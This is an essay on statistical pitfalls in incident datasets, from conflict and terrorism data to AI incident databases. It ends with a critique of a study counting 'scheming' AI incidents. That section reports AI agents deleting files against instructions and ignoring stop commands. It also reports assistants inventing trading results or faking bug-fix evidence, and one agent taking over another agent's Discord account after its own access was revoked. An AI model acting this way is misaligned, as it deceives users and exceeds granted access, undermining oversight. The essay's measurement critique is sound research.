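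The dataset's hosts disputed how much this mattered. In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), Glenn Palmer and three colleagues agreed with about 76 percent of the proposed drops and merges. But they attributed some of the overturned findings to how Gibler's team had repeated the studies, and judged the remaining differences rare and modest. Miller, Gibler and Little replied in *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement* (2021) that the hosts still hadn't examined more than ten thousand changed values and had made substantial errors in both of the hosts' replications. The hosts defended their methods again in a two-page rejoinder, *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* (2020).

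The two sides disagree about the replications, but they agree that most of the proposed removals were justified. The critics have since published their own corrected copy of the data. According to Miller's *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, its second version removes 373 disputes, almost 15 percent, and changes more than 72 percent of the original data. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, Gibler and Miller (2024) then introduced a separate dataset that they say corrects thousands of errors. Researchers now have to choose between competing datasets that cover the same history.

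Corrections can also create a false trend if editors check only some years of the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows for each of two years, and 10 rows in each year are duplicates. If an editor removes the duplicates only from the first year, the dataset will have 90 rows for that year and 100 for the next, a false rise of 11 percent.

### A record year for terrorism

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) is an example of a project that improved its search but left earlier years as they were. In 2012 START, the consortium that runs it, began using tools that covered more sources and automatically picked out relevant articles. The following year CNN obtained the new figures. Its story, which ran in The Algemeiner's *Record High* (2013), reported more than 8,500 attacks and nearly 15,500 deaths in 2012, increases of 69 percent and 89 percent from 2011.

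In *CNN terrorist attacks and deaths hit record high report shows*, START did caution that comparing the two years directly "likely overstates the increase". It added that the rise had begun before the method changed and that considerable upward trends probably remained. But a caveat on a website spreads less widely than the claim of a record. According to critics in Good Authority's *How to fix the flaws in the Global Terrorism Database*, START's own director told a US House committee that 2012 was "the most active year of terrorism on record".

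The critics, political scientist Robert Pape and colleagues, pointed to a database from the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism whose method had not changed. It contained 521 suicide attacks in 2007 and 423 in 2013, while the GTD showed a steep rise. START's researchers replied in Good Authority's *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* that suicide attacks don't represent terrorism as a whole. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the two datasets would disagree about suicide attacks. START's side argued in Good Authority that the inclusion rules differ, since the Chicago database requires two sources for an event and the GTD only one, and that the two trends look similar once researchers allow for such differences.

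Neither argument shows how much of the 69 percent rise came from better searching. If the new method found 30 percent more attacks than the old one would have, the real rise was 30 percent (1.69 / 1.3 = 1.3). If it found 69 percent more, there was no real rise. To measure this, someone would have to run both methods on the same months.

The critics wanted START to collect the earlier years' data again using the new standard, as Good Authority's *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks* explains. This is the best fix in principle, but it doesn't always work. According to its *Using GTD*, START collected data on the attacks of 1998 to 2007 mostly after the fact, when some media sources had already disappeared. START's *History of the GTD* warns of breaks in the data around 1997, 2008 and 2012, so a trend line from 1970 to today crosses all three. AIM's data probably have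 a similar break in November 2024.

### New rules and old records at AIID

AIID now has a break too, because the rules in the guide that took effect in October 2026 apply only to new incidents and those that editors are actively revising. Older records stay as they are until someone cleans them up in a planned project, for which Atherton and McGregor require a defined scope, one consistent rule and a record of changes that allows recovery. This is sensible for a small staff and better than having editors fix old labels piecemeal, but rows from different years will follow different rules, possibly for a long time.

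In the field for the systems involved, for example, new incidents should name both the specific system and a broader class whenever the evidence supports both, but an editor who opens an old incident to fix something else doesn't have to research its missing systems. The guide also expanded the list of standard classes, including those for AI agents and AI coding assistants. A researcher who counts incidents by class may see a sharp rise in coding-assistant incidents in late 2026 partly because editors have started to use the label. The guide also clarified when a campaign's episodes get separate records, so a campaign in 2027 could have more rows than an identical one in 2024.

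Merging duplicate names also changes counts. Suppose one company appears in AIID under two spellings, with 40 incidents under the first and 10 under the second, including 3 listed under both. After an editor merges the two entries, the company has 47 incidents. A researcher tracking the first spelling would see an 18 percent rise with no new incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to note the date of their copy.

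Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. The software moves every reference to the surviving entry and redirects the old entry's number to it. If an editor has merged a parent company with its subsidiary by mistake, the guide advises them to stop editing and preserve the affected entry numbers, because recovery may require work on the underlying database. Creating a replacement entry could make the damage worse. Similar names are therefore only a reason to investigate, and the guide forbids merging on a similarity score alone.

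The opposite problem arises when one name covers several things. Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. ChatGPT has run on a series of models, so a count of ChatGPT incidents over those years combines incidents involving different models. Even a model's name can be too coarse. GPT-4o kept its name through the update that made it excessively flattering. A codebook should have a separate field for the version, with "unknown" as an allowed value. When the source gives no version, an exact incident date at least lets researchers check which models were available that day.

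### Bridging two sets of rules

When a project changes its inclusion rule, it can connect the old and new counts by applying both rules to the same year. Suppose coders do this for 2026 and get 80 incidents under the old rule and 120 under the new, wider one. They then scale up the earlier years:

**bridged count = old count × (new-rule count in the shared year / old-rule count in the shared year)**

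The ratio is 120 / 80, or 1.5, so a year with 40 incidents under the old rule becomes a year with 60.

This assumes that the new rule would have found one and a half times as many incidents in every earlier year too. The assumption fails if the new rule mainly adds a kind of incident that used to be rare. Suppose the extra 40 incidents in 2026 are all near harms by AI agents, and there were few agents in 2022:

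| Kind of incident | 2026, old rule | 2026, new rule | Ratio | 2022, old rule | 2022, bridged by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with generated media | 50 | 50 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Agents acting against instructions | 20 | 60 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Vehicle crashes | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 40 | 44 |

With the single ratio, the estimate for 2022 is 60 incidents, and the count appears to double by 2026. With a separate ratio for each kind, the estimate for 2022 is 44, and the count grows by a factor of 2.7. The second estimate is better, but it still assumes that agents had the same mix of harms and near harms in both years, and it multiplies a count of two, which could easily have been one or four.

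Chance adds more uncertainty. If every incident that passes the old rule also passes the new one, a ratio based on 80 and 120 incidents has a 95 percent range of about 1.3 to 1.7. Adjusting the 2022 count of 40 incidents could therefore give a figure anywhere from 53 to 69, even if the assumption behind the single ratio holds.

Coders can test the assumption by also applying both rules to an early year, or to a random sample of its reports. If the ratio is 1.1 in 2022 and 1.5 in 2026, no single ratio will work for every year. The test requires the reports that the old rule excluded, which many projects throw away. A project that might widen its rule should therefore keep its rejected reports and note why it rejected them. Narrowing a rule is much easier, because coders can remove the existing rows that no longer qualify, provided the fields contain enough detail.

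Coders can also avoid scaling if, after a rule becomes wider, they use a yes/no field to record whether each new row would have passed the old rule. The old series then continues for as long as they fill in the field, and the new series starts in 2026 with no estimates for earlier years. The extra field adds little work. The same approach works for a new source list or a new coding model if the old one keeps running alongside it for a few months.

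### Live databases and frozen releases

ACLED's researchers stopped issuing formal versions of their dataset after the eighth. They now maintain what they call a "living dataset", correcting and adding events as information arrives. They may raise or lower a death toll months or years later. Increases are probably more common, since the researchers enter the lowest reported figure until they have a more reliable one. The ACLED codebook warns users that details can change. Each event keeps its number when it is updated, and a timestamp shows when it was uploaded, which should help users find rows newer than their last download. But no column preserves a row's earlier contents, so users can check them only if they saved the earlier file.

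A live database is useful because people who follow a war need this week's events, and a known error shouldn't stay public for a year until the next release. Prompt correction matters even more for AI incidents, where an entry may name a company or a private person as responsible for harm. If a log shows that they weren't responsible, the editors should correct the entry that day.

However, a live database on its own is a poor basis for trend claims. Two researchers who download it a month apart can get different results from the same code, and neither can tell whether the other made a mistake. UCDP asks users to give the version number in every analysis, and Correlates of War keeps old releases available with documents explaining the changes. But people go on using frozen releases long after better ones exist.

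A project can maintain both live data and frozen releases. AIID already has a live site and dated exports, though Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check the live site before acting on anything they find in an export. An AI incident dataset could correct its live table daily, freeze a numbered release every quarter, and ask that all published trends cite a release. It would log each change between releases with the incident's number and one of the four reasons in the table at the start of this section.

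Suppose the incident count for 2025 rises from 400 in one release to 436 in the next. According to the log, editors added 50 incidents from new reports, removed 22 duplicates and added 8 incidents under a new rule. Someone comparing 2025 with 2024 should leave out those 8 unless the editors also applied the rule to 2024, and should find out whether anyone checked the 2024 incidents for duplicates.

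## Separating more failures from more use and more reporting

A frozen release lets everyone agree on how much a count has risen, but the reason can remain unclear. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The OECD's AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. News sites have widely repeated these figures, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise to "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings".

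That may be right, but the figures fit several other explanations equally well. In terms of the four parts of a recorded count, any row of this table would turn 233 incidents into about 362:

| Explanation | Exposure | Failures per unit of exposure | Recording probability | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | × 1.55 | Same | Same | None |
| Worse systems | Same | × 1.55 | Same | None |
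| More reporting | Same | Same | × 1.55 | None |
| More errors in the data | Same | Same | Same | From 0 to 129 |
| Several changes at once | × 3 | × 0.43 | × 1.2 | None |

The last row fits the count as well as the others do, even though AI systems in that row fail less than half as often per use. The count makes only one explanation unlikely, which is chance. If the incidents were independent of each other, the 95 percent range for the increase would be about 1.3 to 1.8 times.

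Stanford HAI reports that AIID and AIM both show a sharp increase. This agreement is weak evidence that failures have become more common, because both rely heavily on the news. AIM's software also groups articles in four-day windows, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so a story that stays in the news for a month can become several incidents. When they searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

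Stanford HAI's report includes a survey of companies that doesn't rely on press coverage. The share of organizations that reported any AI incidents was 8 percent in both years, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The probability that the survey records an incident still depends on whether the company notices it and is willing to admit it.

### A narrower question

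Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these explanations. An analyst begins with a precise question in four parts, which they call SORT:

| Part | What it specifies | Their example on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
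| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The periods to compare | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

The same harm can produce different rates depending on the unit counted. One person's ten harmful conversations count as ten events if the unit is the conversation, but as one if the unit is the person.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best available evidence:

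- **Tier 1:** An authoritative source gives the figure directly, as with mandatory crash reports.
- **Tier 2:** The analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers.
- **Tier 3:** Experts estimate a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the directions of the rate and of exposure lead to one of four "trajectories":

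| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rises** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falls** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

If the evidence can't establish either direction, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows where data are missing. The other labels describe only direction, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of people it affects grows.

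### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source gives the number of conversations in the self-harm example, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from partial figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18 percent were in the United States. They then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms to scale up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

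OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In January 2024, that share would mean about 51,000 such conversations a week. The weekly estimates add up to roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The harm estimate uses OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about self-harm. The inferred share of undesirable responses was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. At these rates, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

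| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 / 3), which makes the trajectory "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues print the division inverted, as 3/1.7, but give almost the same answer.

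To express their uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

On the same assumptions, the failure rate per conversation fell by more than about 5 percent in roughly 82 percent of draws and rose by that much in 14 percent. Mengesha and colleagues then reduce the combined weight of the four trajectories to about the difference between those two figures and assign the remainder to "unclassifiable". The published 58.6 percent is therefore a deliberately cautious weight, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

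A more serious problem is that they drew the harm and exposure figures independently, although they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If 12 million conversations is twice the true number, then 4 million harmful ones is too, and the harmful share is still a third. The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on the shares they took from OpenAI's tests.

One company ran those tests on its own models using challenging conversations, so chatbots may have done better in typical ones. They also include no models older than GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues apply the results to every company's chatbots, though Google, for example, had published no comparable data on Gemini's users by May 2026.

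If other companies' chatbots had handled 40 percent of the relevant conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the harmful share would have been 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 60, or about 44 percent. Even under this very pessimistic assumption about the other companies, the rate would still have fallen by about a quarter, rather than almost half, as long as OpenAI's own figures are roughly right.

AIID's data would have given a very different answer, because two composite reports accounted for nearly all of a rise from 2 cases to at least 10,014. Mengesha and colleagues instruct analysts not to infer a trend when either period has fewer than three matching incidents, and 2024 had only two. They still cite the AIID figures as consistent with the direction of their main estimate, which gives those figures too much weight.

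Atherton and McGregor advise filing aggregate studies as issues, which should keep most such reports out of future incident counts. But if the old entries stay as they are, 2025 will look far more harmful than later years.

### Choosing a measure of exposure

Data on driverless cars are much better, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, even though the number of reports almost doubled.

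The mileage for 2025 is less certain than the crash count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator. For Waymo's share of the industry, they averaged its share of miles (49 percent) and its share of crash reports (68 percent). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is a problem in a study of crash rates. With 49 percent alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4, and with 68 percent alone, about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls whichever share is used.

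In other cases the choice of exposure can reverse the result. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and many of these scams probably used AI-generated media. The number of American adults online hardly changed, so complaints per person rose by about half. But scammers may have increased their attempts even faster, in which case complaints per attempt fell. Complaints per person measure how likely an American is to lose money, while complaints per attempt measure how often an attempt succeeds. Mengesha and colleagues wanted the rate per attempt, but they abstained from estimating it because they had no usable count of attempts.

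They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In Verizon's records, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records didn't give the firm's size, so missing data may explain the drop. The number of attempted attacks was unknown here too.

The task is the obvious unit of exposure for AI agents, but tasks are getting longer, so the failure rate per task can rise while the rate per hour of work falls. Suppose the average task grows from 10 minutes to an hour, and failures rise from 4 to 12 per 10,000 tasks. The failure rate per task triples, but the rate per 1,000 hours of agent work halves, from 2.4 to 1.2. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs the per-task rate, while the hourly rate is better for judging whether agents have become more reliable at the same amount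 of work. Calculating both requires records of how long agents work as well as how many tasks they receive.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, tried to estimate a failure rate for generative AI as a whole. Their incident index averages AIID's incidents, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about content reports and banned accounts. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models. They set every series to 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent.

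They repeated the calculation leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception excluded both AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023. But the size of the fall varies widely by series. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91 percent between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5 percent between 2024 and 2025.

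Leaving out one series at a time also can't reveal a bias that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage. For missed incidents to explain the whole 80 percent fall, the probability of an incident being recorded in 2025 would have to be a fifth of its 2023 level. A drop that large across all the series seems unlikely, especially since companies have probably become better at detecting misuse. A smaller drop in recording could still explain part of the fall.

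### When the standard changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. With no false entries, the arithmetic is:

**change in recorded rate = change in true rate × change in recording probability**

If the recording probability is stable, the last term is 1. But if the true rate falls to 0.56 of its earlier level, as in the self-harm example, while the recording probability rises by a factor of 1.8, the recorded rate stays about the same.

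Even stable biases don't always cancel, since a constant number of false entries makes any rise or fall look proportionally smaller.

Human rights research shows why it is risky to assume that reporting standards stay the same. Researchers have long scored countries' abuses using annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and the average scores hardly changed in 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that conditions had improved while the organizations writing the reports looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse.

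The State Department's report on Guatemala, for instance, had 329 words on torture in 1981 and 3,669 in 2001. Researchers gave both years the worst score, "frequent" torture, but they had far more information for the 2001 score. Legal standards also changed. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might in future count as torture.

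Fariss's statistical model resembles those that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each country has an unobserved level of respect for human rights in each year, θ, and each scale has cut-off points, α, that separate one score from the next. The probability of the worst score is:

**P(worst score) = F(α − βθ)**

Here β measures how strongly the scale responds to real conditions, and F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Earlier models kept α constant. Fariss let it change from year to year for the scales based on annual reports, but kept it constant for records of extreme events such as genocides and mass killings. Researchers keep updating those records as evidence emerges, and such events are harder to miss than torture in a police cell.

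Suppose β is 1 and θ rises from 0 to 1 as conditions improve. If the report writers also become stricter, so that α rises from 0 to 1, the probability of the worst score is F(0), or 50 percent, in both years, and the scores show none of the improvement. If α for mass killings stays at −2, their probability falls from F(−2), about 12 percent, to F(−3), about 5 percent, and the model can detect the improvement from this fall.

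With this model, Fariss found that respect for human rights had risen. Countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture also now appeared to have better records, which reversed an earlier result that had troubled supporters of human rights treaties.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the improvement came almost entirely from the data on mass killings. They replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical upward trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Cingranelli co-created one of the scales that Fariss's model adjusts, so he has a stake in the dispute. In a reply, Fariss wrote that they had provided little evidence that the standard had stayed the same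 or that human rights weren't improving.

The random-number test is a damaging criticism. If governments stopped massacring people but tortured as many prisoners as before, Fariss's model would treat the steady reports of torture as evidence of stricter monitoring. His evidence that the monitors changed is persuasive, but the size of the improvement he estimates depends on the model's assumption that torture and mass killing followed similar trends.

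Later work looks for the change in the reports themselves. *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (Arnon, Haschke and Park, 2023) distinguishes bias that enters when organizations compile reports from bias that enters when coders score them. AI incident data need the same distinction. A project can test its coders by having them score a random mix of old and new reports with the dates removed. If today's coders include more of the 2023 reports than the original coders did, the coding standard has loosened. This test can't detect a change in journalists' standards, because a failure that no newspaper covered in 2023 left no report to rescore.

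The threshold for reporting AI incidents may fall and later rise. Reporters may cover smaller and smaller failures while agents are new, then lose interest once failures such as deleted files become common.

### Checks on a rising count

Analysts who can't measure the recording probability can still use several checks to see how much of a rise in the count a change in that probability might explain. Each relies on a different assumption, so it makes sense to use more than one. Suppose a dataset's count of files that AI agents deleted against instructions doubles from 100 to 200 in a year.

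The first check is a fixed panel of sources. If the sources that the project searched in both years supplied 60 of these incidents in the first year and 84 in the second, the panel's count rose by a factor of 1.4. An analyst could also use a panel of people, counting only the incidents from contributors who were active in both years. When Mengesha and colleagues examined AIID, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so a few enthusiastic newcomers could noticeably raise the count. But a panel can't correct for its members' growing interest in AI.

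A comparison series can address that problem if it is affected by the same change in reporting but not by the suspected cause. Reports of files lost to ordinary software, such as a faulty backup program, are one candidate. If the same sources reported 25 percent more of these losses while the true number stayed constant, a doubling in reported agent deletions becomes a 1.6-fold increase after correction (2 / 1.25). The correction is too small if editors became interested in AI failures specifically, since that interest wouldn't have increased reports about ordinary software.

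Official counts can provide a better comparison for some kinds of incident. For example, reported driverless-car crashes rose by a factor of 1.9 between 2024 and 2025. If a news-based dataset's count of the same kinds of crash had risen by a factor of 2.5, the probability that it recorded a given crash would have risen by about a third (2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32). An analyst could then ask whether coverage of AI agents probably changed by a similar amount, though reporters who cover cars may be quite different from those who cover software.

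The third check uses severe cases because reporters rarely miss them, which is also why Weidmann looked at the deadliest attacks in Africa. If deletions that shut down a business rose from 20 to 26, a factor of 1.3, while the total doubled, much of the increase probably came from better reporting of small failures. But small failures might also have become more common, an objection Cingranelli and Filippov raised about torture and mass killing. Severe cases are also usually few, so the estimated increase is imprecise. Allowing only for chance, the 95 percent range for a rise from 20 to 26 is a factor of about 0.7 to 2.3.

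People can also notice a severe harm without connecting it to AI. A suicide enters official records, but a chatbot's role in it may be discovered only if a relative reads the messages. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean that more families are checking the messages.

The last step is to divide each estimate of growth by the growth in exposure:

| Check | Growth in failures | Failures per task if use tripled | Failures per task if use grew by half |
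|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.0 | × 0.67 | × 1.33 |
| Fixed panel | × 1.4 | × 0.47 | × 0.93 |
| Comparison series | × 1.6 | × 0.53 | × 1.07 |
| Severe cases | × 1.3 | × 0.43 | × 0.87 |

If use tripled, every version puts the failure rate well below its earlier level, and even the top of the range for severe cases is about a fifth lower. The analyst can reasonably report that agents failed less often per task. If use grew by only half, the raw count suggests that agents got worse, but the three checks give small changes in both directions, so the analyst should draw no conclusion about whether the failure rate changed.

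## A test case: the loss-of-control counts of 2025 and 2026

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Loss of Control Observatory, makes the most prominent claim about a trend in alignment failures in everyday use. It identified 698 incidents from posts on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, with 65 in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. This is the study that the OECD's monitor recorded as a single incident.

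The researchers define "scheming" as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers don't share. They count an incident as "scheming-related" even if the system only pursues such goals or only acts covertly, so an agent can qualify by openly deleting files against instructions or by hiding what it did.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour ("disobey") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5.

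| Stage | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Screening | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts | 0.49% |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

The abstract describes the 183,420 screened posts as "transcripts", which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. They are posts that contain an image or link and that a cheap model flagged as possibly relevant. The stronger model rejected more than 99 percent of them.

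Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the team must have scored the autumn posts months after they appeared. So a change of coding model can't explain the rise. But if the team also collected those posts late, some users would already have deleted theirs, and the first month's count would be too low.

The team merged posts about the same event, so the 112 posts about Summer Yue's deleted emails, out of 895 in total, counted as one incident. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as Claude and deleted data, within 60 days. The researchers describe a final manual review of every group with three or more posts, but their list of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review".

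That review left some mistakes. The team counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, but described two of them as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of several agents' failures. One of the five concerns a deleted database with records on more than 1,200 executives, which appears to be Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The team also grouped 11 posts about Claude deleting home directories as one incident, though the posts were spread over 90 days and the team elsewhere treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of separate events.

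These errors are too small to produce a 4.9-fold rise. They might even hide part of a rise, because the more often Claude deletes someone's data, the more likely two separate deletions are to fall within 60 days of each other and be merged.

### One score for evidence, severity and strategy

The score is meant to measure how strong and credible the evidence of scheming-related behaviour is, but under the rubric it also depends on how serious and strategic the behaviour was. A 5 is for clear evidence that makes a scheming-related explanation more likely than a mundane one, but where the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. A 6 requires strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity. A 7 requires the system to have taken several strategic steps or noticeably concealed something. An 8 is for behaviour that is more severe, more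 clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert.

A full log of an agent making one small forbidden edit could therefore get a 5, and so could a cropped screenshot of an agent that seems to have wiped a company's backups and lied about it. A rise in the average score could mean that agents were behaving worse or that users were documenting incidents better.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one, the attack on Scott Shambaugh, scored 8. Most of the incidents in the headline trend would therefore have dropped out if the model had scored them one point lower. The researchers tell the model in their prompt that scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should be a reliable guide to trends. But only 30 incidents scored that high, about six a month, and the published trend includes every incident that scored 5 or more.

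The prompt also calls for separate ratings of misalignment, covertness and harm, so the team already has most of what it would need to split the score. METR, for example, grades overreach and deception separately, so readers can see that 25 of its 44 agent incidents involved both, and that in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Readers can't make the same count from the observatory's total of 698, because a score of 5 or 6 may reflect misalignment, covertness, or both.

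### What 52 posts can establish

To check the scoring, the researchers picked 52 posts, a mix of examples of each behaviour and posts that matched the search terms but showed nothing relevant. Two experts scored every post, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.70. They discussed any post where their scores differed by more than two points. The team then averaged the two experts' scores and compared nine language models with the result. Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across repeated runs.

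Opus 4.6 agreed with the average of the two experts' scores about as well as another human would have, which is a good result. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that its 0.77 exceeds the agreement between the two humans, but that comparison favors the model, because an average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two at 0.70 would agree with their average at about 0.76. The 0.77 may be a little high, since the team chose the best of nine models on the same 52 posts it used to report the score.

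The more serious problem is that a kappa for the whole scale doesn't measure how often the model gives a 5 or more to a post that doesn't deserve one, and the count depends on that rate. The model accepted 0.49 percent of the screened posts, so a false-positive rate that high could in principle produce every incident. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and Opus 4.6 had rejected every one, its rate could still plausibly have been as high as 6 percent, enough for 11,000 false positives among the screened posts. It would have to reject about 3,000 irrelevant posts without a mistake to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

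At least some of the incidents are sound. Yue's and Shambaugh's cases are well documented, and the researchers read many of the others themselves, especially the high-scoring ones. But the validation can't show whether 90 percent of the 698 are sound or only 40 percent.

### Why constant false alarms can't explain the rise

If the model wrongly accepted a fixed share of posts, false incidents would grow only in proportion to the number of posts. Screened posts rose from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last, a factor of 1.7. At a constant acceptance rate, the first month's 65 incidents would have grown to about 112, which leaves about 207 of the last month's 319 unexplained. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew less, by a factor of 1.3.

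The researchers also tested the trend statistically. Daily incidents grew by about 47 percent a month over the whole period, and by roughly 27 percent a month after they controlled for the volume of both kinds of post. It is very unlikely that chance or a general increase in talk about AI explains this growth.

However, the mix of posts may have changed as well as their number. Suppose screened posts about agents are much more likely to be accepted than the rest, and that they multiply while ordinary chatbot complaints grow slowly:

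| Invented figures | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Screened posts about agents | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted, at 3 in 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Other screened posts | 29,000 | 43,000 |
| Accepted, at 2 in 10,000 | 6 | 9 |
| All accepted | 66 | 309 |

Accepted posts increase 4.7 times while screened posts increase 1.7 times, although the chance of acceptance hasn't changed for either kind of post. The calculation is the same whether the accepted agent posts show real failures or honest mistakes that look like disobedience in a screenshot. In the real data, the accepted share rose from 0.21 to 0.60 percent of screened posts, so an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be enough to explain the rise.

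### Whether the incidents are alignment failures

An incident can be real without being an alignment failure, if the system lacked the ability to do better or someone manipulated it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data. They instruct the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, but some of the cases they describe are hard to reconcile with that rule. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity "misinterpreted" a request to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive. In another, a stranger persuaded an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund to send about $270,000 in tokens. By the definitions in earlier sections, the first looks like lack of ability and the second like misuse.

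The researchers acknowledge that limited ability may better explain the database deletions and other severe harms. They also include Yue's case under misalignment and write in their summary that the agent ignored several commands to stop. They don't mention her explanation that the incident began when the agent lost her original instruction while compressing its memory.

Several other entries base their account of the motive on the system's own words. One assistant said it invented trading results "to sound authoritative", and another said it faked evidence of a bug fix "so you'd stop being angry". Like the Replit agent's apparent confession, these statements don't establish that the deception was strategic. The researchers advise caution about cases that rely on a model's written reasoning, and the same caution should apply to its confessions.

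An article on the study in Sify, an Indian news site, went further, arguing that no AI is scheming, cheating or lying and that people should watch the companies that make it instead. The objection to the vocabulary is partly fair, since a screenshot can't reveal an intention, but it does little to weaken the count. In one reported case, an agent whose access to the chat service Discord had been revoked took over another agent's account to keep posting. If this happened, the agent's operator has a problem whether or not "scheming" is the right word for it.

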